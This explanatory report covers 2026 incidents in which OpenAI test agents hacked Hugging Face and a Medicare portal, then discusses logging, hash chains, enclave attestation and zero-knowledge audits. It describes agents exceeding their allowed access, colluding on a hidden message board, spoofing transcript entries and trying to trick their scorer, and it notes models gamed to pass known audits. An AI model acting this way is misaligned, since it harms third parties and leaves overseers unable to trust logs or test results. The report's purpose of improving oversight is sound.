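A forecast or a spot check can show how often a system fails, but an investigator needs a record made at the time to find out what the system did at a particular moment. Two incidents in 2026 show how much such records can establish and how long they can go unread. Both involved agents that OpenAI was running internally with reduced safeguards, so they are better evidence about logging than about how OpenAI's products behave.

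### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into parts of its production systems during ExploitGym, an internal test of hacking ability. Hugging Face found the attack through AI-assisted detection, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were involved.

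OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes how the company discovered its agents' link to the attack. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network, not about the attack. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI made the link public on 21 July.

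The attribution therefore depended on matching the records of two companies. Hugging Face also says it recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from logs on an outside computing service that the agents had used, in a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

### What METR could reconstruct

OpenAI then invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. They worked in OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

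The researchers worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The copy had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, and many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems directly or run the internal model behind most of the attack, but they could ask for more data and question OpenAI's staff.

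These records had several gaps:

- OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can miss agents that behaved in unexpected ways. After METR pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI added all the transcripts that mentioned the message board.
- The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated these and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. For most agents, the best available answer to what they were doing at 14:00 on 11 July is an estimate.
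- METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the actions that had written them. It concluded that its transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the board, partly because system resets had wiped some of the rest. With a sample of 100, the margin of error on such a figure is about six points either way.
- OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights that would have let them alter it. METR thinks they probably made no important changes but cannot rule it out.

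Three people could not read this much text in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model missed a large amount of data in an early chart, and in its summaries it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. METR never caught the model lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed if the model had.

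The investigators also disagree about why the agents attacked. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's report gives a similar explanation. METR, which read the agents' reasoning, thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the test would score them so they could trick the scorer. METR's explanation fits the fact that many of the agents were already confident their task was impossible. But OpenAI had the same transcripts, so even a log that includes an agent's reasoning may not be enough to establish why it acted.

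### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent with the task of researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a government website for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

- The access took place on 18 June between about 18:00 and 19:00 UTC, which was early on 19 June in Canberra.
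- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented it during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- On 10 September, Canberra time, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an address for tip-offs from the public.
- The agency checked that inbox once a day, and its staff saw the email on the afternoon of 11 September. They confirmed the security flaw on 15 September.
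- The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

OpenAI began the review because of the Hugging Face attack, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The company later said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, and should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The government's systems had not detected the access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

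OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, and that a review had found no evidence of access to patient records. The review could have missed such access if OpenAI's log of the run was incomplete.

### Recording, noticing and reporting

In both cases OpenAI's systems had recorded evidence of the access long before anyone at the company recognised it.

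| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 11 to 13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI recognised what had happened | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the organisation affected | 20 July | 10 September |
| Time from access to recognition | 9 days from the first day | Up to 55 days |
| Time from recognition to notice | Same day | At least 29 days |

Better recording would have done little to shorten the delay over Medicare. OpenAI needed to search its records sooner and then tell the agency what it had found. On 1 August, an outsider would not have known about the 18 June incident, although the evidence was in OpenAI's files. A provider's silence about a period is therefore weak evidence that nothing went wrong during that time.

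People can receive an alert without understanding the problem behind it. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, and advised that the run did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. They shut the server down and preserved its storage, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand why the message board mattered. Tests of hacking ability resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) faults OpenAI both for missing warning signs and for failing to act on them.

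People may also recognise an incident and not disclose it. Nolan (2026), a reporter at Fortune, writes that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks.

### What an agent's log should contain

A log can support a claim about one moment only if it has enough detail for someone else to work out what the agent received, what it did and which protections were active. The table shows a hypothetical log entry for an agent running release 43 from the earlier example release record.

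| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 June, 14:00:03.412 UTC; action 212 of run 8114 | When did this happen, and in what order? |
| Configuration | Release 43 | Is this the system that the testers tested? |
| Inputs | The user's request and the text of a file the agent had opened | What prompted the action? |
| Tool call | Delete the file draft.txt | What did the agent try to do? |
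| Output | "1 file deleted", from the file server | What actually happened? |
| Filter decision | Misuse score 0.12, limit 0.80, allowed | Did the safeguards run, and what did they decide? |
| Human approval | The user approved at 14:00:01 after seeing the file's name | Who agreed, and to what? |

The time should be in UTC because local dates can mislead. Australian documents date the Medicare access to 19 June and OpenAI's email to 10 September, but in UTC these events fell on 18 June and 9 September.

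The configuration field should record the system prompt, safeguards and surrounding software as well as the model's name. The copies of GPT-5.6 Sol in the Hugging Face attack ran without the public product's safeguard classifiers or system prompt. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, using Codex's system prompt and surrounding software cut the model's tendency to attack out-of-scope systems by more than 99%, though OpenAI does not give the number of runs. If the effect is anywhere near that large, a log that recorded only "GPT-5.6 Sol" would fail to distinguish two systems with very different risks.

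The log should include everything the model read, not just the user's request. Agents on the message board received assignments from other agents, and METR thinks they may have treated these as instructions. The log should also distinguish a filter that ran and found nothing from one that was off. When a person makes a decision, the log should record what that person saw, so that an investigator can tell whether the staff who let the June run continue had the information they needed.

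With a deployed agent, several companies may hold these details. The provider has the model's inputs and outputs, while the tools may run on a customer's computers. The provider and the customer both need to record a shared run number, or an investigator will have to match the log entries by time and content, as METR did.

### Privacy, storage and retention

An agent's log can be more revealing than a chat history, because it may include every email, medical file or password the agent accessed. Companies can limit who reads it, but strict limits slow investigations, as Anthropic found when it investigated faults in its systems in 2025.

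Storing one investigation's records is cheap. At four bytes per token, a transcript of five million tokens takes up about 20 megabytes, so 1,300 of them would fit on a memory stick. A service with a million such runs a day would produce about 20 terabytes a day, or seven petabytes a year, before compression. Reading the transcripts costs far more than storing them. METR used roughly $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided for free. That is about $300 per transcript, although the sum also covers the message board and some experiments.

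Deleting logs early protects privacy but can destroy evidence before anyone looks for it. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 30 days, the record of 18 June would have been gone weeks before the August review. Some laws, such as the EU's rules for high-risk systems, set a minimum retention period. A company can also delete some fields sooner than others, for example removing the text of documents after 90 days but keeping times, release numbers, tool names and filter decisions for years. An investigator could then still see that a classifier was off, but could not judge whether the answer was harmful.

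### A hash chain over three entries

An investigator also needs to know that nobody has edited the log. A hash chain makes edits detectable by including the hash of the log so far in the calculation for each new entry. Suppose a log has three entries:

1. At 14:00:00 the user asks the agent to tidy a folder.
2. At 14:00:02 the software notes that the classifier is off.
3. At 14:00:03 the agent deletes a file.

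Call the entries e₁, e₂ and e₃. With H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two pieces of text, the logging software calculates

h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ e₂), h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ e₃).

Suppose the results are 91c4, 5e07 and d82b (real hashes are much longer). The software sends d82b to an outside party at 14:00:04. A month later, somebody changes the second entry to read that the classifier was on. Its hash becomes, say, 30fa, which goes into the third calculation and changes the final value too, perhaps to 7b16. An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 7b16, compares it with the outside party's d82b, and knows that the log has changed.

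Without the outside copy, whoever edited the entry could recalculate the later hashes and present a consistent chain ending in 7b16. They could also cut entries off the end, since the first two entries form a valid chain by themselves.

If OpenAI had logged each new message in a hash chain and sent the latest hash outside its systems every minute, METR could have checked whether agents had altered earlier messages before OpenAI copied the board. Agents in control of the logging server could still have changed messages logged since the last hash was sent, or written false new ones.

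### Merkle trees and shorter proofs

Checking a single entry in a hash chain is inconvenient. To verify the first of a million entries against the final hash, someone has to recalculate every later step and see entries that may concern other people.

A Merkle tree arranges the hashes in pairs. For four entries, the software calculates

a = H(e₁), b = H(e₂), c = H(e₃), d = H(e₄),

then joins these in pairs to get p = H(a ‖ b) and q = H(c ‖ d), and finally calculates the root, H(p ‖ q). It sends only the root to the outside party.

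To prove that e₃ is in the log, the provider supplies e₃, d and p. The checker hashes e₃ to get c, combines c with d to get q, and combines p with q. If the result equals the root, e₃ was in the log when the provider sent the root.

The proof needed two hashes for four entries. Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree, and so one hash to the proof. For n entries the proof needs about log₂ n hashes, so for a log the size of METR's copy of the message board, with 1.2 million entries, it needs 21. At 32 bytes each, they total less than 700 bytes.

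A customer could use such a proof to check the entry for their own request without seeing anyone else's. The provider should add a random value to each entry before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess a short entry, such as "classifier off", and confirm the guess by hashing it. If the provider later has to delete an entry for privacy reasons, it can erase the text and random value but keep the hash, and the proofs for all other entries will still work.

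### False and missing entries

Neither structure can show that an entry was true when the software wrote it; a hash chain would preserve a false entry unchanged. Agents in the ExploitGym runs found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. In one transcript, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". METR found clear evidence of such false entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All of them were small, obvious tests, and METR warns that it could have missed subtler ones.

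OpenAI's report seems to contradict this, stating that none of the manipulation it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Perhaps OpenAI meant different logs, or did not count small tests. But METR had the transcripts and gives an example, so its finding is safer to rely on. To guard against such false entries, the tool or server that carries out a command should record it separately, where the agent cannot reach the record.

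A hash also cannot prove that the log contains every event. If the software never records an action, the hash chain stays intact, and checking it will not reveal the omission. METR found signs that agents had also exchanged files on outside services that its copy of the message board did not cover. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* relays a report that outside investigators had identified more than ten previously undisclosed websites where OpenAI's agents communicated during a test.

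An auditor can test whether a log is complete by taking events from another record and looking for them in the log, as METR did with its 100 messages. If one log misses 10% of actions, another misses 5%, and the gaps are independent, both logs miss only 0.5% of actions. But an intruder who disables both logs creates the same gap in each, and comparing them will not reveal an action missing from both. This is why records held by another organisation are valuable, and Hugging Face's records allowed OpenAI to confirm the link.

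### Live monitoring since the incidents

OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of its internal coding agents, but paid less attention to research runs. By 26 August it had extended this monitoring to evaluations and reinforcement learning for its frontier models, and it plans to cover every run in which a model has tools. The monitors check for signs of deception, data theft and attempts to bypass security. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It was still developing a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

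The rule about pausing may matter more than the extra detection, since staff had seen the June alert and let the run continue. OpenAI says the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the system after studying the incident, so this doesn't show how well it would catch something new. OpenAI's report gives no rate of misses or false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flagged one run in 1,000 and checked 100,000 runs a day, staff would have to rule out 100 false alarms a day.

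OpenAI offers customers an "auto-review" mode in Codex. A second model examines tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run, and either blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments on runs from the Hugging Face incident, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Hugging Face has changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

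The agents in the July attack wrote very openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the scorer. The AI Security Institute's findings suggest that later models may be harder to monitor this way. Records of tool calls and network traffic would then become more important, because they do not depend on what a model writes in its reasoning.

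## Cryptographic records that tie an audit result to a running model

A provider that keeps an unalterable log still decides what goes into it. An outsider therefore needs evidence that the provider could not have made up to verify which model answered a particular request and whether that model passed an earlier safety test. Researchers have proposed getting this evidence from processors that sign statements about the software they run and from mathematical proofs about a model's calculations.

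### What the hardware measures

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that can prove which code and data it loaded. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory, so the owner of the computer should not be able to see or change what happens inside, even with full control of the operating system. Older TEEs had room only for small programs, but newer ones can hold a complete virtual machine, which is enough for a language model.

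When an enclave starts, the hardware takes a measurement by hashing each component in turn, much as in a hash chain:

m₁ = H(firmware), m₂ = H(m₁ ‖ software image).

If one byte of the firmware or the software changes, the measurement m₂ changes too. The chip signs the measurement with a secret key that no software can extract, producing a signed statement called an attestation. A checker verifies the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the measurement with that of software they already trust.

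The enclave's software can add its own data to what the chip signs. Typically it adds a public key it has just generated, so people who encrypt a message with that key know that only this enclave can read it.

Model weights are often too large to include in the startup image, so the enclave loads them later and its software hashes them. The measurement therefore covers the weights only indirectly, and a checker has to trust the measured software to hash them correctly.

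### From an audit to a served answer

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to link a safety score to later answers. The provider does not have to show its weights to the auditor, and the auditor does not have to show the test questions to the provider. The protocol works as follows:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the audit's code and test data.
2. An enclave starts from a public software image, generates a pair of keys and publishes an attestation that includes the public key.
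3. The provider and the auditor check the attestation. The provider then uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted code and data.
4. The enclave runs the audit in a sandbox, an isolated area that keeps malicious code in the model or the audit from tampering with the rest of the enclave. The only output is an overall score.
5. The chip signs a statement linking the model's hash, the audit's hash and the score. The enclave publishes the statement in a transparency log, a public append-only record in which later alteration can be detected.
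6. To serve users, a new enclave downloads the audit statement and refers to it in its own attestation. The provider uploads the model again, and the enclave shuts down if the hash does not match.
7. With each answer, the enclave returns a fresh attestation that covers the model's hash, the user's prompt, the answer and the score.

If M is the model, R the score and Sign the chip's signature, the two main statements are

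A₁ = Sign(H(M), H(audit), R) and A₂ = Sign(H(M), prompt, answer, R).

H(M) appears in both, which ties the answer to the audit. The first signature in the published pseudocode leaves out the score R, although the accompanying text describes the score as part of the statement. An implementation must include R in that signature, because otherwise someone could publish a false score beside a genuine signature.

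The log prevents a provider from showing different scores to different customers, but it contains only the results that reach it. Schnabl and colleagues do not consider attackers who merely block messages, so an operator could perhaps stop a bad result from being published and try again with another model. The auditor would have to keep a separate list of audits that started.

### One answer at 14:00

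Suppose the model with hash a91f refused 980 of 1,000 harmful requests in an attested audit on 3 June. On 20 June a pharmacist asks the service whether two medicines are safe together. Her software receives three things:

| Time | What arrives | What the software checks |
|---|---|---|
| 13:59:58 | The serving enclave's attestation, with measurement 3e77, a public key and a reference to the audit | The manufacturer's signature is valid, and 3e77 belongs to the published serving software |
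| 13:59:59 | The log entry of 3 June: model a91f, audit 5b20, 980 of 1,000 refused | The entry is in the log, and the regulator approved audit 5b20 |
| 14:00:03 | The answer, with an attestation naming model a91f, the question, the answer and the score | The hash matches the log entry, and the question and answer match what she sent and received |

Between the second and third rows, the software encrypts her question with the enclave's public key. If the provider had switched to weights with hash 62d0 on 10 June, the enclave would have shut down while loading them, and an answer from an ordinary server would have had no valid attestation. Months later, an investigator can repeat every check from the saved files without asking the provider for anything. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that users could also show such an attestation to a regulator as proof that an audited model had misbehaved.

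The published protocol does not include a time in the attestation, and it omits the details that would stop somebody from replaying an old one. To date the answer, the pharmacist's software could put a random number in the request, which would show that the enclave signed the answer after she asked. It could then immediately send a hash of the attestation to a public log, which would show that the signature existed by 14:00:04.

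A larger gap is that the serving enclave checks only the model's hash against the audit. In the prototype, each test had its own system prompt and sampling temperature. Unless the measured serving software fixes these settings, the pharmacist may get an answer from the tested weights under an untested prompt. In the release-record example, a new system prompt alone caused 20 new failures.

### What the prototype cost

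Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, covering multiple-choice knowledge, summarization and toxic requests. They also ran the model on ordinary processors and ran a 16-bit version on a graphics processor (GPU).

| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
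|---|---|---|
| Enclave with 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary machine using 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Ordinary machine using 8 cores, at the enclave's hourly price | $3.01 | 3.54 |
| GPU | $0.12 | 202 |

In their introduction, Schnabl and colleagues give the enclave's cost as 2.2 times that of CPU inference and 21.7 times that of GPU inference. The first figure is correct, but the second is the ratio of the ordinary 4-core machine's cost to the GPU's. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

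Little of this came from the enclave's protection, which slowed the model by only about 10%. The enclave had no GPU and needed a larger machine at twice the hourly price. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on GPUs that support confidential computing to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference, but they did not build one.

At the prototype's speed, 1,000 answers of 100 tokens each would take about 15 hours and cost $5.80. An auditor could accept that, but few users of a public service would wait almost a minute for each answer.

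### Auditing a compressed copy

The prototype's enclave could not hold the full-precision model, so the protocol has an optional preparation step. An enclave loads the full model, compresses it with measured software, hashes both versions and publishes an attestation linking the two hashes. The provider can then have the compressed copy audited and serve the full model to users.

The attestation proves that the provider derived the copy from the model it serves, so the provider cannot submit an unrelated model for the audit. But compression can change a model's refusals even when its other scores stay steady, so the attestation does not support Schnabl and colleagues' claim that the provider can convince others that the audit is a "valid approximation" for the full model. The error can also favour the provider, as with the damaged copy of Gemma-7B described earlier, which gave no unsafe answers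 because it barely worked.

The prototype's results do not settle whether an audit of the compressed model also applies to the 16-bit model. On 500 toxicity prompts, the enclave's compressed model gave 12 toxic answers (2.4%) and the 16-bit model gave 13 (2.6%). On the multiple-choice test, the compressed model scored 51.4% and the 16-bit model 58.9%, partly because the compressed model gave more answers that the software could not read. A provider could avoid this uncertainty by serving the compressed copy that the auditor tested.

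### Services and proposals in 2026

Companies already sell inference inside TEEs, mainly to protect customers' data. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes the checks for its Model Vault Encrypted service. A program on the customer's side verifies evidence about the CPU and GPU before it sends anything, and refuses the connection if the measurements do not match an approved policy. Cohere publishes the policies as signed releases and includes an attestation certificate with every response. It says the measured software is open source and reproducible, so customers can rebuild it and compare the measurements.

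This goes further than a version label, because customers can check the serving software themselves. But Cohere does not list the model's weights or any safety audit among the things it attests. A valid certificate shows that approved software is running on genuine, properly configured hardware, but not that the model passed a test. Cohere is also describing a product it sells.

Others are working on standard formats for the certificates. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a signed receipt of less than a kilobyte for each answer. The receipt contains the time and hashes of the model, the request, the response and the enclave's attestation. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a document that individuals can post through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Posting a draft does not make it a standard,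 and a draft expires after at most six months unless somebody updates it. The July 2026 version expires on 6 January 2027.

The draft is unusually clear about what a receipt leaves unproved:

- The model's hash is the software's own statement. It does not by itself prove that the software loaded those weights.
- The hashes of the request and response do not prove that the model produced that response to that request.
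- The receipt covers the CPU's enclave, even if a GPU did most of the calculation.
- The enclave typically gets its attestation at startup. A valid receipt shows that a key belonging to the attested software signed it, but not that the answer dates from the time of the attestation.

Tsyrulnikov leaves transparency logs to a later version. The receipt has no field for an audit result or a system prompt, so an investigator would have to find those through the model's hash and the enclave's measurements.

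*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a longer chain. It starts with a signed record of the training data, followed by records of the weights, any compressed copy and the deployment, and ends with a signature on each answer. Each record contains the hash of the one before it, so an investigator could trace an answer back to the training data. However, the chain has no record type for safety tests. For a compressed copy, it records how much the weights in each layer changed, but not whether the copy still refuses harmful requests. The draft, dated 31 March 2026, expired on 2 October.

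*AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), another Internet-Draft, points out that a public key carried in the receipt itself shows that nobody has altered the receipt, but not who issued it. To confirm who issued it, the checker has to get the issuer's key from somewhere else.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies attestation to a language model that helps a public agency score grant proposals. The agency wants to keep its scoring rules secret so that applicants cannot tailor their proposals to the model, but a rejected applicant may want proof that the agency followed its declared procedure.

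In this design, the agency signs a manifest containing the hashes of the approved model, scoring rules, prompt template and serving software, and puts it in a transparency log before any evaluation. For each proposal, the enclave signs a bundle containing the measurement, the output, a time from an independent timestamping service, and the hashes of the original document, the cleaned-up text and the full input. An appeals body can then check whether the agency used the approved configuration on the right document.

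The manifest covers more of the configuration than the weight match in *Attestable Audits*, and an investigator looking into one particular moment needs the independent timestamp. But the software that strips hidden text from proposals runs outside the enclave, so the appeals body would have to repeat that step on the original document to confirm that nothing important was lost. Bicakci presents an architecture rather than a working system and does not measure its cost.

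### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A provider can also prove facts about a secret model with mathematics alone. It begins with a commitment, a published value that fixes the model without revealing it:

c = Commit(W; ρ),

where W stands for the weights and ρ is a random number that the provider keeps secret. A good commitment is hiding, so nobody can learn W from c, and binding, so the provider cannot later claim that c stood for different weights.

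The provider then supplies zero-knowledge proofs, each of which shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. For an audit, the statement is "the weights behind c score 980 out of 1,000 on this test". For a served answer, it is "the weights behind c produce this answer to this question". The value c serves the same purpose as the model's hash in *Attestable Audits*. The checker needs only the proof and a short key for verifying it, not a signature from a chip maker.

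South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, demonstrated this on several kinds of small model. They converted each model into a circuit, a long list of arithmetic steps, and used a type of proof that is short and quick to check. These were the costs of proving one calculation:

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of the key needed for proving |
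|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 390 MB |
| LSTM, an older type of sequence model | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 0.10 seconds | 4.1 GB |
| nanoGPT, a tiny language model | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 219 GB |

A language model needs a separate proof for each token, so a 100-token answer from nanoGPT would take about 77 hours to prove, although several machines could share the work. Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the enclave prototype, has 32,000 times as many parameters as nanoGPT.

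South and colleagues suggest two ways to manage the computation that proofs require. In "predict, then prove", users get their answers at once and the proofs later. Alternatively, the provider proves only the answers that someone challenges. If the provider secretly used another model for 5% of its answers, 59 random challenges would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those answers. Users would have to treat a missing proof as a failure, since a dishonest provider could otherwise blame a technical fault. The method also rounds numbers to fit the circuit, so a proof may describe a slightly different calculation from the one the provider's GPU performed.

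The 2024 timings are a poor guide to how much computation proofs need now, because proof systems vary and the work depends on the model's design, the length of the text and how the system represents numbers. In April 2026 Bicakci still called proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters "computationally prohibitive", but gave no timings. He treats them as a medium- to long-term alternative to TEEs.

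### A certified model that fails on new data

A model can still lack the property it was certified for even if every signature and proof is valid and the service runs exactly the model that passed the audit. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a provider who knows the test data in advance can prepare a model that behaves well on those data and badly elsewhere. In their experiments, a model could pass an audit with over 99% accuracy and then score under 30% on fresh samples from the same population.

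In such a case, the cryptographic proof is valid, but it covers only one set of test questions, and customers want to know about the questions they will ask. Checking that the deployed model matches the certified one does not help, because they are the same model. Standard statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data did not reliably reveal the deception either.

Luck and colleagues examined nine earlier certification schemes. Three were exposed to this problem, and three more would be if the audit used public data. The experiments used six datasets on subjects such as employment, credit and crime, and mainly tested decision trees, which classify a case through a series of simple questions. Preliminary tests suggest that the problem extends to small neural networks. The study did not test language models, so its figures do not estimate how badly a certified chatbot could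 behave.

The general problem applies to chatbots, though, and can arise without bad intent. If a model's training data includes a public list of harmful requests, the model may learn to refuse those requests without learning to refuse similar ones. South and colleagues prove scores on public benchmarks, so their certificates are open to this objection.

*Attestable Audits* offers partial protection, because the auditor can upload secret questions and the provider learns only the overall score. But the prototype used public benchmarks, and a user who sees only an audit's hash cannot tell whether its questions were secret. A provider could also submit many versions to the same secret test and keep the one that scored best, possibly by luck.

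### Fresh test data and the size of the sample

The remedy is to fix the model before anyone chooses the test questions:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to its model.
2. The auditor draws a fresh random sample of test cases and sends it to the provider.
3. The provider proves how the committed model performs on that sample.

An enclave could replace the proof in the third step, as long as the log shows that the model's hash came before the sample. The provider cannot adapt the model to questions that did not exist when it committed to the hash, so the sample gives a fair estimate of the model's error rate on that kind of question.

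Hoeffding's inequality shows how large the sample must be. If the auditor draws n independent cases, the chance that the observed error rate differs from the true rate by δ or more is at most

2e^(−2nδ²).

For a margin of 0.02 at 99% confidence, the auditor sets this to 0.01 and solves for n:

n = ln(200) / (2 × 0.02²) = 5.298 / 0.0008 ≈ 6,623.

Halving the margin to 0.01 would require four times as many cases, or about 26,500.

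A pass guarantees less than the margin suggests. Suppose the auditor wants to approve models that comply with at most 2% of harmful requests. To avoid rejecting a good model by chance, the auditor passes any model with an observed rate of up to 4%, which is 264 failures out of 6,623. A model with a true rate of 6% could have an observed rate of 4% by chance, so a pass shows only that the true rate is no more than 6%. In general, if the target is t and the margin is δ, the pass mark is t + δ, and a pass shows that the true rate is at most t + 2δ.

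For rare harms, the earlier calculation for trials with no failures gives a much tighter limit than Hoeffding's inequality, which has to hold for every possible error rate. If the model fails on none of the 6,623 cases, the auditor can conclude with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.07%.

The time and cost depend heavily on the method. In the prototype's enclave, 6,623 answers of 100 tokens each would take about 100 hours and cost about $38. With the 2024 proof system, proving even one-token answers from nanoGPT would take 213 days on one machine.

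Once the provider has seen the questions, the auditor cannot safely use them again. Audits of a provider that released a new model every month would need almost 80,000 new cases a year. An enclave reduces that number by keeping the questions secret, though the provider still learns a little about them from each score.

As with any test, the result holds only for requests like those in the sample. Sampling recent conversations would be better than using obvious test prompts. An enclave could in principle let an auditor test a secret model on private conversations without either side seeing the other's data.

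### What still has to be trusted

Enclaves replace trust in the provider with trust in the hardware's maker. In the *Attestable Audits* prototype, the maker is Amazon, which also runs the cloud. Anyone who obtained a manufacturer's signing key could produce false attestations. Researchers have also published attacks on several TEEs, including side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from observable behavior such as timing. Checkers can reject software or firmware with a known flaw, but if somebody discovers in September that attackers could forge attestations in June, the pharmacist's saved file becomes much weaker evidence.

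Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers. This makes forgery harder but leaks more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two systems has an independent 1% chance of being broken, and that breaking a system lets an attacker forge its results and steal the model or the test questions. The attacker could forge matching results only if both systems were broken, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance, but could steal the model or the test questions if at least one was broken, which has about a 2% chance.

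Operators can still switch off the enclaves, send some users to unprotected servers or run an enclave in a debugging mode that exposes its contents. Customers are protected only if their software checks every attestation and rejects answers whose attestation fails. Somebody must also decide which measurements to approve. Bicakci warns of a conflict of interest when the organisation under scrutiny maintains the approved list, and would prefer an independent custodian.

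The list could become long. OpenAI's system fingerprints took 223 values under one model name in two months. If each value came from different software that an enclave would measure, the custodian would have to approve 223 measurements and would probably approve most of them without a new safety test.

Components outside the measurement can still change the answer. A router may choose another model before the request reaches the enclave, and a safeguard classifier may run on a separate server. An agent's tools return text from computers that nobody has attested. *Attestable Audits* gives each session a fresh enclave with empty memory. This stops one user's data from affecting another's answers, but the design therefore does not cover an agent that keeps notes between sessions.

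Measured software can also contain mistakes. The compiler bug that affected Claude in August 2025 could have produced bad answers inside an enclave with a valid attestation. Attestation would have helped more with that month's routing fault. If the long-context servers had a different measurement, each misrouted answer would have carried evidence of where it came from.

The quality of the audit is still a matter of judgement, and keeping the test secret makes it harder for outsiders to judge. The pharmacist can confirm that model a91f refused 980 of the 1,000 requests in audit 5b20, but she relies on the regulator to check that the requests were realistic and that the grader recognised harmful answers. After retiring the test, the auditor could publish the questions and grading rules. Anyone could then check them against the hash in the log and see how demanding the audit was.

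## Approving changes in advance: medical devices and the EU's high-risk systems

A hash or an attestation can show that a system has changed, but not whether an earlier approval still covers the new version. Regulators have traditionally required a new approval for each significant change, which is slow for software that its makers retrain every few months. Lawmakers in the US and the EU have adopted similar rules to avoid this delay. The maker describes its planned changes, and how it will test them, before the first approval. It can then make those changes without another approval, but other significant changes still need one.

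### The US change control plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that helps to diagnose or treat patients. A manufacturer normally needs the FDA's agreement before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA proposed an alternative for machine learning in 2019 and Congress authorised it in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A manufacturer can now include a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in its application. If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

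The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced the FDA's 2024 edition of the same title. Both editions ask for the same three parts. In the 2024 edition they contain the following:

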